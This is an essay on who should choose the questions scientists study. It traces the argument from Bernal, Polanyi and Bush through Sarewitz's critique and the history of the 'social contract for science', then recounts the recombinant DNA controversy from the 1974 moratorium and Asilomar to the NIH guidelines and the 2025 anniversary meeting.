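# Pace and Direction in Science: Who Should Choose the Questions Researchers Study

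## The claim and the postwar bargain behind it

Governments pay for much of the world's basic science, which is research done to understand something, without a particular application as its goal. According to *Saving Science* (Sarewitz, 2016), US federal spending on basic science rose from $265 million in 1953 to $38 billion in 2012, a twentyfold increase after inflation. For much of that time, the scientists who received the money decided largely among themselves what to study. An old dispute in the politics of science is how much say the public, which pays for research and lives with its results, should have over the questions researchers take up.

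In *Limiting science*, David Baltimore (1978), a microbiologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had won a Nobel Prize in 1975, argued that society must determine the pace of basic science but "should not attempt to prescribe its directions." He was replying to critics of his field who wanted molecular biologists to work on fertility, for example, and to keep away from genetics or aging. He appealed to what he called a traditional pact, under which scientists are responsible for choosing the direction of their own work, and he thought basic science could not be effective without it.

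Direction here means which questions researchers study. Pace is how fast research advances, and it depends on money, people, equipment and any delays that the rules require. Baltimore's pact is now usually called the social contract for science, an unwritten bargain in which the public funds research and lets scientists choose the questions, in return for expected benefits.

Pace and direction, the two halves of his formula, are easy to tell apart at the extremes. A parliament that cuts the whole biology budget by a tenth slows biology down, while one that takes the same sum entirely from research on aging chooses a direction. But every budget has to be divided between fields at some point, and a five-year wait for one kind of experiment is hard to classify as either pace or direction.

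### How outsiders influence research

People outside a laboratory can influence its work by funding it, permitting it, or controlling its publication. If a heart charity turns down a botanist's application, the botanist can still look for money elsewhere. If a hospital ethics committee refuses to let a doctor enrol patients in a trial, the trial cannot go ahead even if a donor would fund it. Control over publication comes after the work is done. A company's lawyers, for example, may hold back a chemist's paper until they have filed for a patent, which prevents other chemists from building on the result in the meantime.

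The reason for a restriction matters as well as the means. An incidental restriction is a rule on how, where or when people do research, such as a requirement that chemists handle volatile solvents under a fume hood. It applies whatever the chemist hopes to find. A substantive restriction bars a kind of research because of what someone would learn or make, as when a manufacturer forbids its staff to test whether its product causes cancer.

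An incidental rule can be so burdensome that it stops the work, and then the researcher may not much care whether the rule was incidental or substantive. But the two kinds need different justifications. A safety rule needs evidence that doing the research is hazardous, while a ban on a question needs some reason to think that the answer, or the thing made, would itself be harmful or wrong. Baltimore's formula easily allows safety rules, such as a requirement to use fume hoods, but substantive restrictions are harder to reconcile with it.

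### Bernal's case for planning

The bargain that Baltimore called traditional grew out of a dispute in the 1930s and 1940s. Before the Second World War, American academic scientists had no general source of public money. The federal government paid for specific projects, including coastal surveys, standards of weights and measures, research for farmers at the land-grant universities, and a wind tunnel for aircraft design. Scientists had also been arguing since the First World War about their responsibility for what others did with their work, especially the use of poison gas.

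In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal argued that scientists should work with governments to direct research towards the public good, and that public needs should shape what scientists study. Many on the scientific left went further and rejected the distinction between pure and applied science, arguing that all proper science should serve the needs of the people. Bernal did not claim that bureaucrats could plan research in detail, but the most famous reply to the planners is strongest against that idea.

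His book reflected a wider mood. In January 1943 the Association of Scientific Workers filled a large London hall for a meeting which resolved, in the words of its official summary, that research would no longer be an end in itself. Polanyi (1962) recalled in *The Republic of Science* that reports of research under the Soviet five-year plans had encouraged the resolution.

### Polanyi's reply

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist at the University of Manchester, founded the Society for Freedom in Science with the biologist John Baker to resist the planning of science. The American physicist Percy Bridgman later joined them. By 1962 Polanyi had developed his argument against planning into a theory of how science stays coordinated without anyone in charge.

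He begins by arguing that scientists who pick their own problems are still co-ordinating their work. People shelling peas would shell just as many if they were put in separate rooms. But if scientists were separated in this way, each would soon use up the problems that follow from what everybody already knew, and research would come to a standstill. Scientists co-ordinate by reading one another's results and adjusting their next steps to what the others have found.

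Polanyi then asks the reader to imagine that someone needs a giant jigsaw finished as fast as possible and takes on helpers. The approach that works is to have them all work on the same puzzle in sight of one another. Whenever one helper fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it has made possible, and whoever is best placed takes it. Sharing out the pieces equally would be useless, because few of the pieces in any one pile would fit together. Giving each helper a duplicate set would be hardly better, because the team would do little more than its best member could alone.

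He uses this to argue against central planning. Nobody has seen the finished picture, so the work can only go forward step by step, and each helper knows which steps are possible only for the stretch of edge and the pieces he is watching. A director would have to watch every stretch at once. If the helpers waited for his orders, together they could do no more than he could alone. Polanyi compared the process to a market. Scientists adjust to each other's work through published results, as buyers and sellers adjust to each other through prices, with no one in command.

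This arrangement is less permissive than it sounds, because Polanyi wanted scientists to be free from outside control but still subject to each other's judgment. Journals reject papers that look implausible, and he observed that few laboratories would accept a student of extrasensory perception. No scientist can judge more than a fraction of science, but each can judge the fields next to his own, and these overlapping judgments form what Polanyi called scientific opinion. In his view, scientific opinion governs appointments and should also govern grants, moving money towards subjects that are producing discoveries and away from those that have stopped. He conceded that it sometimes suppresses original work, but thought the risk worth taking. In his scheme, the profession sets the directions and individual scientists follow their curiosity within them.

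Polanyi also argued that practical benefits are doubly unpredictable, since nobody can foresee the discoveries or what will come of them. He concluded that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." His example came from January 1945, when someone on a BBC programme asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any. Within months the atomic bomb had exploded, releasing energy at the expense of mass as Einstein's equation describes. If two well-informed people could not see an application forty years after the theory appeared, Einstein could hardly have been aiming at one.

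Polanyi's jigsaw analogy is a strong argument against an official who wants to tell each scientist what to do next, but a weaker one against Bernal. A patron can ask the helpers to start with the corner that has the boat in it without knowing where any piece goes. The analogy also assumes that everyone wants the whole picture and that no part of it could hurt anyone, so it is of little use when the public would rather leave a part undone. Polanyi knew that governments could stop research. He cited the Soviet Union, which had halted genetics for twenty-five years, and he allowed that people might one day come to abhor the progress of science and end whole branches of it. His theory explains why outsiders cannot steer research towards chosen benefits, but it does not show that they could never have a good reason to close a branch. The unpredictability he stressed does mean, though, that nobody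 could say in advance what would be lost by closing it.

Polanyi's historical evidence is weaker than his theory. In 1945 Sir Charles Darwin, a physicist, wrote a memorandum for the University Grants Committee, which advised on state money for British universities, asking the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi sat on the chemistry committee and found its list vague and trivial. After a year the Society sent the universities a letter recommending seven new schools of research, and almost nothing happened. The proposal for a strong school of analytical chemistry never reached Polanyi at Manchester, where he was a professor of chemistry. He concluded that a central authority cannot improve on spontaneous growth, but the episode seems better evidence that universities ignore recommendations that come without money. A funder with a budget is in a different position, and the United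 States was about to create several.

### Bush, Kilgore and the public purse

Scientists who follow their curiosity without thought of consequences still have to explain why taxpayers should support them. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had run American wartime research, supplied the explanation. According to OpenMind's *What Place for Science in our Culture*, President Roosevelt asked him in November 1944 how the country could use science in peacetime, and Bush answered in under eight months with the help of about forty experts.

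His report, *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), argued on economic grounds that the government should fund basic research. Industry, medicine and the armed forces all draw on a stock of basic knowledge, which the war had run down, and private firms will not replenish it because the returns come too late for their shareholders. It also argued that scientists should choose what to study, since no one can tell which research will prove useful. Bush wrote that progress on a broad front results from "the free play of free intellects", by which he meant people working on subjects of their own choice, out of curiosity about the unknown. Critics later named this reasoning the linear model, in which money spent on basic research leads in time to cures, products and weapons.

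Senator Harley Kilgore had begun work on a rival plan in 1942. He shared the New Dealers' faith in co-ordinated federal action, and his first bills would have directed research towards public needs and spread the money across the states. His opponents thought the money should simply go to the best scientists. Most of those worked at a few elite universities, such as Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, so the principle also benefited the people defending it. Kilgore and Bush both wanted the federal government to fund research, but they disagreed over whether elected politicians, who answer to voters for the spending, should help decide its purpose.

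Bush's language and much of his design prevailed. The National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950, settled on competitive grants to individual scientists for projects of limited length, with other scientists judging the applications. *The Changing Temptations of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Bernal later dismissed the idea of the scientist as a free agent as a pretence. He thought competitive grants were also a form of planning, but a bad one, open to prejudice and personal interest.

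He had a point, and people on the other side of the argument have since made it too. *Trivial Pursuits* (Scherz, 2016), which calls for more room for curiosity, describes researchers constantly adjusting their interests to what funders will support. Most American government grants run for two to five years and favour hypotheses almost sure to be confirmed. Young biologists strain to explain why the cell cycle is essential to curing cancer. The geneticist Didier Stainier moved his laboratory from the United States to a Max Planck Institute in Germany because he expected that staying would mean shifting towards work on therapies. When a government announces a large new programme on cancer or the brain, the earmarked money draws researchers away from other questions, even if the government believes it is only setting the pace. To leave direction alone, a funder would have to be careful about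 how it pays as well as how much.

### Two defences of freedom

People in this debate give two separate reasons for leaving scientists alone, often in the same paragraph. The first is that freedom produces more discoveries. Bush and Polanyi both believed this, and Baltimore made a similar claim when he defended the pact as necessary for effective basic science. This is a claim about results, so evidence could refute it. If steered research produced more discoveries, the same reasoning would support steering.

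The other reason is liberty. On this view, people may study what they like, much as they may read or say what they like, whether or not anything useful comes of it. Bridgman came close to this view in 1947, when he called artificial limits on a scientist's tools or subject matter unthinkable. He also complained that holding scientists responsible for the social effects of their discoveries would give them a duty that other occupations do not have. For Polanyi, the two reasons were nearly the same, because the free community of scientists was his model for a free society of autonomous individuals, as Hartl (2012) explains in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*.

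The arguments from liberty and from results are worth separating because they protect different things. Liberty is a strong ground for objecting to a ban or to censorship, and some constitutions guarantee it. But it doesn't entitle anyone to public money, just as freedom of the press doesn't oblige the state to buy every citizen a printing press. To defend an unconditional grant, a scientist has to argue from results, and that argument gives little protection to research that people expect to lead to harm.

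Polanyi saw the difficulty about money but denied that he was asking society to subsidise scientists' private pleasures. He thought the public also wants to understand the universe, and pointed to the excitement in newspapers over new work in astronomy. He thought universities should have the courage to ask voters for support on those grounds. If he was right, knowledge itself is part of what the public gets for its money, even when a discovery has no practical use. Bush's promise of health, jobs and security raised far more money, and later critics could check whether it had been kept.

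### Sarewitz's objection

Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society at Arizona State University, is the most sweeping of those critics. He calls Bush's sentence about free intellects a "beautiful lie." He argues that science advances fastest, and benefits society most, when someone steers it towards solving practical problems. Without that direction, in his view, it drifts into unreliable results that nobody has to test in use.

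Sarewitz's main example is the Department of Defense. Engineers built the first digital computer in the 1940s to calculate the paths of artillery shells; it cost about $500,000 and had no immediate commercial use. When military computing outgrew the science behind it, the department's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for work at MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and elsewhere, and in effect founded computer science as an academic discipline. Military orders kept the young transistor industry alive in the early and mid-1950s. Of thirteen technical advances essential to the iPhone, Sarewitz traces eleven to military investment. Polanyi was writing about academic science and expressly excluded industrial and government laboratories, so some of these examples don't count against his argument. Computer science does, because an outside patron with a practical need opened up a whole field of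 fundamental research in universities.

Breast cancer research is a closer test, because outsiders chose among proposals that scientists had already judged. Fran Visco, a trial lawyer and breast cancer patient, led a coalition of patient groups that lobbied Congress for new research money. The director of the National Cancer Institute had told her group that the research community's own interests set its priorities and that these were hard to change. In November 1992 Congress appropriated $210 million for a programme that, through an accident of budgeting, was run by the Army. The Army let patients help select projects. In its first round the programme funded work on a targeted therapy that reviewers at the National Institutes of Health had rejected several times, because conventional wisdom held that such therapies would not work. That research led to the drug Herceptin. Dennis Slamon, the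 lead scientist, credited the patients and admitted that he had perhaps doubted they could do the job.

In this case scientific opinion was wrong and lay people helped to correct it, which counts against the view that specialists always choose best. But a scientist had the idea for the therapy. The patients and the Army supplied a goal and were willing to take risks, and they let the laboratory decide the steps. The success did not last. Twenty years later, Visco concluded that the money had mostly benefited individual scientists, who rushed from one fashionable gene or protein to the next. Sarewitz blames the programme's lack of power to co-ordinate the rest of the field. A follower of Polanyi would say that money had displaced judgment, and we cannot tell from this case which explanation is right.

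In *Must Science Be Useful?* (The New Atlantis, 2017), readers answered Sarewitz mostly with counterexamples. The biologist Stephen Curry listed plate tectonics, nuclear fission and monoclonal antibodies among the results of undirected research. Michael Merrifield, who headed a physics and astronomy school at Nottingham, noted that he had read the essay on the World Wide Web, a by-product of particle physics, over a wireless link that used methods from radio astronomy. Kenneth Silber cited rapamycin, a drug now used to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs. It came from a bacterium in soil that a medical expedition collected on Easter Island in the 1960s to find out why the islanders did not get tetanus. Scherz objected more generally that the military is good at applications, but that these applications rest on theory that usually began in curiosity.

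Sarewitz replied that the same examples, examined closely, support his case. Fleming found penicillin while studying resistance to infection. Scientists built the Web to solve their own practical problem of sharing information. Radio astronomy itself grew out of work at Bell Labs on noise in overseas telephone calls. He is right about these histories, but they don't prove his case. Most important technologies grew out of both curiosity and practical work, so which one gets the credit depends on where the history begins. Both sides also choose their examples from the successes, which don't show how often either kind of research fails. Jeff Tsao and Venkatesh Narayanamurti, who had both worked in the physical sciences and engineering, took the most defensible position in the exchange. They wrote that curiosity drove quantum mechanics at first and that technology also drove it later, so a sensible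 policy would couple science to practical needs at some stages and leave it alone at others.

Sarewitz then conceded that the unfettered pursuit of knowledge deserves public support and protection from demands for relevance. He borrowed the physicist Alvin Weinberg's suggestion to treat the purest basic science as an overhead, funded at a fixed fraction of all technical spending. This is very nearly Baltimore's rule, under which politicians set the amount and scientists choose the questions. The remaining dispute is over how much research the rule should cover. Sarewitz would reserve it for the purest work and steer any research the public funds in order to improve people's lives.

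His cases show that outsiders with money and a clear problem can sometimes draw good science in a direction it would not otherwise have taken, which weakens Polanyi's claim that nobody can shape it. But none of the cases involves a ban, so they provide little evidence about whether outsiders can judge which questions people should leave alone.

### Whether anyone agreed to the contract

The social contract for science was never a signed agreement, and the phrase is newer than the arrangement it describes. The political scientist David Guston traced the phrase's history in *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000). Neither Bush's report nor John Steelman's later federal science report used it. Guston found two likelier sources. Don K. Price, a scholar of science policy, wrote about the actual contracts and grants that tied universities to the government,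 and the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman described a social contract among scientists that maintained their standards of conduct towards each other. Robert Frodeman and Carl Mitcham, in the same magazine's *Beyond the Social Contract Myth*, dated the popularity of contract language to the two decades before 2000. The physicist Harvey Brooks gave the bargain its standard definition only in 1988, when he wrote that science promised social benefits and received unusual self-government and "financial support free of strings."

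So the contract is a later description of a set of real habits. Guston sees in them a solution to a problem every patron faces, which is that the people doing the work know more about it than the people paying for it. An insurer in that position sends out inspectors and offers discounts for good behaviour. For decades the US government did neither, trusting scientists to police their own honesty and the linear model to turn discoveries into benefits. Even peer review, which many scientists consider central to the arrangement, cannot have been one of its original terms, because in 1945 there was no consensus that the government should use it to distribute money.

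Nobody made the pact, so it cannot bind a later public, and the tradition Baltimore invoked was only about thirty years old in 1978. His argument therefore depends on the other half of his sentence, the claim that basic science works badly under any other arrangement.

According to Guston, the trust was already weakening when Baltimore wrote. From the late 1970s Congress investigated scientific misconduct and worried that research was doing too little for a weak economy. It responded with monitoring, through an office to oversee misconduct investigations, and with incentives, through laws such as the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, which let universities own and license inventions that came from public grants. Others date the end of the contract much later. Lisa Margonelli, in *No Longer Free of Strings* (2025), called it "clearly defunct" after the federal government had cut science funding and shifted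 its priorities towards industry and defence. In July 2026, after the firing of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, an article in the magazine's collection *Perspectives on Science's "Social Contract"* discussed who should decide how taxpayers' money funds research, the same question that had divided Bush and Kilgore in 1945.

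## The recombinant DNA controversy

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, including Baltimore, publicly asked molecular biologists worldwide to put off certain experiments with DNA. Their field had benefited from the postwar bargain, under which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, paid for much of the work and scientists judged one another's applications. Over the next four years biologists argued among themselves, and then with city councillors and members of Congress, about who could restrict their work and on what grounds. Prompted by the argument, Baltimore and another biologist, Robert Sinsheimer, wrote essays on limiting science in 1978.

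### Joining DNA from different organisms

Most genes are stretches of DNA that carry the code for a protein. Bacteria carry some of their genes on plasmids, small rings of DNA that they copy as they multiply. In 1972 biologists in California found that an enzyme named EcoRI cuts DNA at particular sites and leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA that the same enzyme has cut. They could use it to open a plasmid, insert a piece of DNA from another organism, such as a toad, and put the enlarged ring back into a bacterium. All the bacterium's descendants then carried the toad gene, so biologists could grow as many copies as they needed to study it. If the bacteria also made the gene's protein, they might become a cheap source of insulin and other drugs. Biologists called the joined molecules recombinant DNA.

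Most of these experiments used a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, and other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. Biologists worried that a laboratory bacterium with a gene for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer might escape and infect people, or pass the gene to bacteria already living in them.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had run into this objection in 1971. He planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial genes and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned to protest. After consulting other colleagues, Berg postponed that part of the work, though no rule obliged him to. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), by Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, recounts the episode. Some evidence already suggested that SV40 was less dangerous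 than Pollack feared. Several million people had received it by accident in early polio vaccine, and experts who reviewed the data in January 1973 saw no change in their cancer rates.

### The 1974 letter

In June 1973, Herbert Boyer spoke at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting of specialists in New Hampshire. He described how he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Two researchers in the audience asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. The discussion took place on the last morning and lasted about half an hour. Those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and they also voted to publish the request. Singer and Söll wrote that nobody had yet established any hazard but that it was prudent to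 take the possibility seriously.

The Academy turned to Berg, who picked six colleagues and met them for one day at MIT in April 1974. With four more signatories, they published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974) in Science on 26 July. They asked scientists to observe a moratorium on two kinds of experiment until someone had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. The first was making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to form toxins. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other viral DNA. They also urged caution with other animal DNA, asked NIH for an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might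 never happen.

This restriction was substantive because it ruled out experiments for what they would make, though nobody objected to the knowledge they would produce. While it lasted, a few biologists set part of the direction of research for the rest of the field, without any government ordering it. Even among biologists, it mattered who sat on the committee. Cohen asked to join, and Berg turned him down. When Cohen learned that the committee had met without a plasmid expert, he threatened to write his own letter, and Berg invited him to sign the committee's.

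Baltimore (2017) says in his lecture slides, *Asilomar*, that scientists everywhere honoured the moratorium and that the only known violations were in the Soviet Union. The moratorium was probably easier to obey because the scientists who proposed it had promised a meeting within months to reconsider it.

### The Asilomar meeting

That meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg drew up the final list of about 150 participants, around 90 of them American. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. Baltimore told the opening session that if the scientists could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

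They nearly failed. On the second day a panel on plasmids proposed an elaborate scheme of restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist with experience of epidemics, asked which panel members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and few could raise their hands. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the moratorium lifted without such rules. Sydney Brenner of the Molecular Biology Laboratory in Cambridge, England, promoted the most useful suggestion of the week, biological containment. If researchers worked only with bacteria, plasmids and viruses that could not survive outside a laboratory, an escape would matter much less. By the next morning one group had designed a safer virus on paper.

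On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public, which paid for the research, would insist on a say. One lawyer described the scientists' legal liability for accidents and suggested that the secretary of labour might end up with final authority over their rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves.

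The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and the participants approved it just after the lunch bell with four or five votes against. Cohen protested that he couldn't support wording he hadn't seen. Anderson later said he had voted in favour because he hadn't had time to think it through. Support was therefore weaker than the vote suggests. But the participants clearly decided that most work would resume under safeguards matched to its estimated risk, and that some experiments would not go ahead. The next day a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, which made following it a condition of federal funding.

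### Matching containment to risk

The National Institutes of Health (1976) released its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set a minimum level of both physical and biological containment for every permitted experiment with *E. coli*. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explained the two scales for working biologists. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice in handling microbes, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks where staff showered on the way out. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory *E. coli* with its usual plasmids or viruses, through EK2, a deliberately weakened combination, to EK3, an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals or people.

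The strictest conditions applied to "shotgun" experiments, in which a biologist inserts a mixture of fragments from an organism's entire DNA without knowing which genes they contain.

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, EK2 with P4 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, adult tissue | P2 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, embryos | P2 | EK1 |
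| Harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

The advisory committee had almost no data on actual harm, so it reasoned by analogy. It considered DNA from primates the most likely to contain viruses that infect people, or genes that would work in them. It considered embryos less likely than adults to carry viruses, and bacteria that already exchanged genes with *E. coli* unlikely to produce a combination that had never occurred in nature. A biologist who had purified a fragment to 99 per cent and shown that it contained no harmful genes could lower either the physical or the biological containment by one level.

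The guidelines also barred some experiments outright:

- using DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, such as smallpox virus, or from tumour viruses above the lowest risk class
- inserting genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum
- making a plant disease more virulent or able to attack more species
- giving microbes a drug resistance that they don't acquire naturally, if it could spoil a treatment
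- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
- growing more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless the committee made an exception.

Singer conceded that the best laboratories could probably have contained these organisms too. The committee barred them because a failure would be so serious. British experts, who drew up their own rules the same year, did not specifically prohibit anything.

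Apart from those six prohibitions, the guidelines regulated methods, but in practice they also affected what biologists studied. Nobody had certified an EK3 system by January 1977, so shotgun work on primate DNA required a P4 laboratory, and only a few existed. A biologist without access to one had to study something else or wait.

### Cambridge and Congress

Scientists wrote most of the guidelines, although Fredrickson held a public hearing before issuing them. At first the guidelines applied only to research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), and the penalty for a violation was the loss of a grant. Other agencies soon applied them to their own grantees, but companies could ignore them.

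The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, did not think this was enough. According to Time's *Doomsday* (1977), the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that something might crawl out of a laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". In July 1976 the universities suspended the more hazardous of the permitted experiments at the council's request, and an eight-member citizens' board reviewed the guidelines.

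The better-informed critics objected to how and where biologists did the work. In *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?*, a debate printed in The Harvard Crimson, a Harvard biologist said that scientists must be free to ask any question but not to endanger other people. The guidelines required laboratories to control insects, but the biologist's own building was fifty years old and overrun with red ants that nobody could get rid of. Even Fort Detrick, the army's germ-warfare centre, had 423 infections and three deaths in twenty-five years despite careful containment. The biologist wanted the research moved to a few isolated national laboratories.

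The citizens' board instead recommended letting the research continue in Cambridge under the NIH guidelines and some extra rules, including a community representative on each institution's biohazard committee. In February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and passed an ordinance adopting this approach. Laypeople had delayed some work for about seven months and tightened its methods slightly, but they had not prevented researchers from studying any question. This was only one city, and the board started from rules that scientists had already written. But the outcome is evidence against the idea that the public cannot judge such matters.

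The 1977 bills in Congress were more about who would decide than about which experiments to allow. A Senate bill would have created a national commission, with compulsory seats for non-scientists, to license all recombinant DNA research, including work in industry. House bills were just as extensive but did not require lay members, and scientists liked them better. Biologists then lobbied hard against any law. David Baltimore said the outcome of their efforts would decide whether America kept its tradition of free inquiry or fell "under the fist of orthodoxy." None of the bills passed. The New York legislature approved a licensing law, which the governor vetoed after similar lobbying, while Maryland made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the state.

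Richard Berger, an assistant attorney general of New York, answered the lobbyists in *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge* (1978). He accepted that only scientists could identify and estimate the hazards, but argued that the public's representatives should decide how much risk people bear and for what benefit, as they already did for air pollution and nuclear power. He added that biologists were used to risks that most people would refuse, and that competition for results and grants tempted them to cut corners. Two breaches of the guidelines had already been reported. Berger's distinction is sound, and it leaves scientists a large role. It also suggests that a commission with lay members would have threatened free inquiry much less than Baltimore claimed, since it would have dealt mainly with safety.

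### Stich on risk

Berger thought biologists knew too little for anyone to attempt a risk analysis. The philosopher Stephen Stich thought one was possible, and in *The Recombinant DNA Debate* (1978) he described what it should look like, after first rejecting arguments that would make a risk analysis unnecessary.

He wrote that if scientists had an unqualified right to pursue any inquiry, a researcher could give plutonium to preschool children to see what happened. Nobody accepts that, so the right has limits, and appealing to it can't settle whether a given experiment is within them. He noticed that opponents of the research attributed this argument to its defenders more often than the defenders used it. He found a weaker principle much more plausible, under which research should be allowed if banning it would do only slightly more good than harm, but not if a ban would do vastly more good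 than harm.

The bare doomsday argument also failed, because it would prohibit nearly all science. Its proponents said that no benefit could justify even a tiny chance that recombinant DNA would produce an unstoppable germ. But nobody can prove that the next new chemical or crossbred plant won't cause a catastrophe. The same reasoning also counts against a ban on the research, since a future change in climate might threaten a famine that only rapid genetic alteration of crops could prevent.

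Stich took more seriously the view that people should not go ahead until they know with considerable assurance that disaster is very unlikely. He objected that this counts dangers and ignores benefits. What he wanted was an estimate of both, and he showed how to begin one for an epidemic. Four things would all have to happen:

1. someone makes a bacterium that causes disease
2. it escapes from the laboratory
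3. it can live outside
4. it competes successfully with microbes that natural selection has already shaped.

The probability of the epidemic is the product of the probabilities of the four steps leading to it, each calculated assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Biologists can measure the probabilities of escape and survival, and the probability of the epidemic can't be higher than the product of those two. For the other two steps, Stich would use the highest probability that any responsible scientist defends. If the benefits still outweigh the risk, the experts' disagreement doesn't matter.

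Suppose, for illustration, that one culture in a thousand leaks and one leak in ten thousand survives outside the laboratory. The risk from a single culture then cannot exceed one in ten million, even if every later step toward harm is certain. But if laboratories grow a hundred thousand cultures a year, the upper limit for all of them together is about one in a hundred each year. The method therefore has to count the whole field's experiments, and it is reassuring only if the measured probabilities are very small or the remaining steps are also unlikely.

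People also disagree about how to weigh the harms and benefits they have estimated. Stich thought the obligation to avoid harm was often stronger than the obligation to do good. This would seem to favour a ban, but harming people means making them worse off than in the normal course of events, and nobody could say whether that course included the research. If it did, a ban would harm the patients the research would have cured, and if it did not, the research would harm anyone infected as a result. Stich hoped to avoid the separate problem of weighing lives against money, because the main benefits he expected were also to health.

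Other critics feared that governments would misuse the knowledge, for example to breed people for menial work. Stich replied that almost any research could yield knowledge that someone might misuse, and that nobody can tell in advance which research will. Cutting enzymes like EcoRI, for example, had come from an area that biologists considered dull. He also found it odd that people who didn't trust institutions to prevent abuses would trust them to enforce a ban on research.

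Stich was too optimistic about governments. The historian of science Matthew Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that the Soviet Union had started a secret biological weapons programme shortly before Asilomar, and members of the Soviet delegation were involved in it. Stich's four steps don't cover such a case, because a weapon maker chooses a germ that survives and releases it on purpose. An American ban would not have stopped the programme, so his doubt about bans was better founded than his confidence in institutions.

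### How the rules were relaxed

NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. By then biologists had some of the evidence Stich was asking for. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, experts concluded that nobody was likely to turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a dangerous gut infection by accident. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist who had called for tighter restrictions in 1974, now put the strain's chance of surviving outside the laboratory very low. Later changes came gradually. Baltimore thought they were possible because the guidelines were not law and scientists judged them. A statute would certainly have been slower to amend. Talbot (1983) records in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, however, that the NIH committee overseeing the guidelines came to include laypeople as well.

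Baltimore said in 2017 that no danger had ever materialised and that the guidelines had been too strict. Decades of work under looser rules are strong evidence that the ordinary experiments were safe, because the good record continued after most of the strict containment had ended. The record is weaker evidence about the experiments that the 1976 rules barred, such as those with botulinum toxin genes, because it consists mostly of other work. No one can count the discoveries lost to the delay.

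Whether the caution was reasonable in 1974 is a separate question. Fredrickson insisted that a fair judgment of Asilomar must leave out both the absence of disasters and the later benefits, because nobody there knew of either. He was right, but the participants can still be judged on how they handled the evidence they had. Anderson and a colleague brought experimental evidence to the meeting that the laboratory strain rarely passed its plasmids to other gut bacteria. The participants had little time to consider this evidence, and more people with experience of infectious disease might have helped them assess it.

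### Criticisms of Asilomar and the 2025 reassessment

Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, made this complaint and also criticised how the organisers chose participants, limited the subjects for discussion and handled dissent. He suggested inviting nominations from public health, environmental and occupational health organisations, but admitted that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, had objected at the time in an open letter to the meeting. Its members said that molecular biologists could not regulate the research wisely on their own, and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The meeting never formally discussed the letter.

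Sinsheimer, who attended, complained later in 1975 that the participants had not explicitly considered the broader social and ethical implications, including the eventual genetic engineering of humans (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025). Baltimore acknowledges that the organisers left human gene alteration and biological warfare for the future. Berg had defined their job as bringing experts together to find out what they agreed on about the risks. Another reason for omitting weapons was that many people thought the recent Biological Weapons Convention had dealt with them.

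This is a reasonable defence of a short meeting about laboratory safety, but it is a poor reason to treat Asilomar as a model for deciding other questions. Baltimore no longer treated it as one in 2017, when he told his audience that the newer disputes over embryos and gene editing were religious, ethical and moral, and needed more public involvement.

Money was also left out. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg learned to his horror that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly moved to patent a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

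In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The organisers deliberately included younger researchers, social scientists, activists and Indigenous participants, but some critics still thought scientists had too much control. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported an open statement that challenged the democratic legitimacy of any proposals from the meeting. Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025), published in *Science*, argued that scientists' tradition of self-regulation had protected their autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust.

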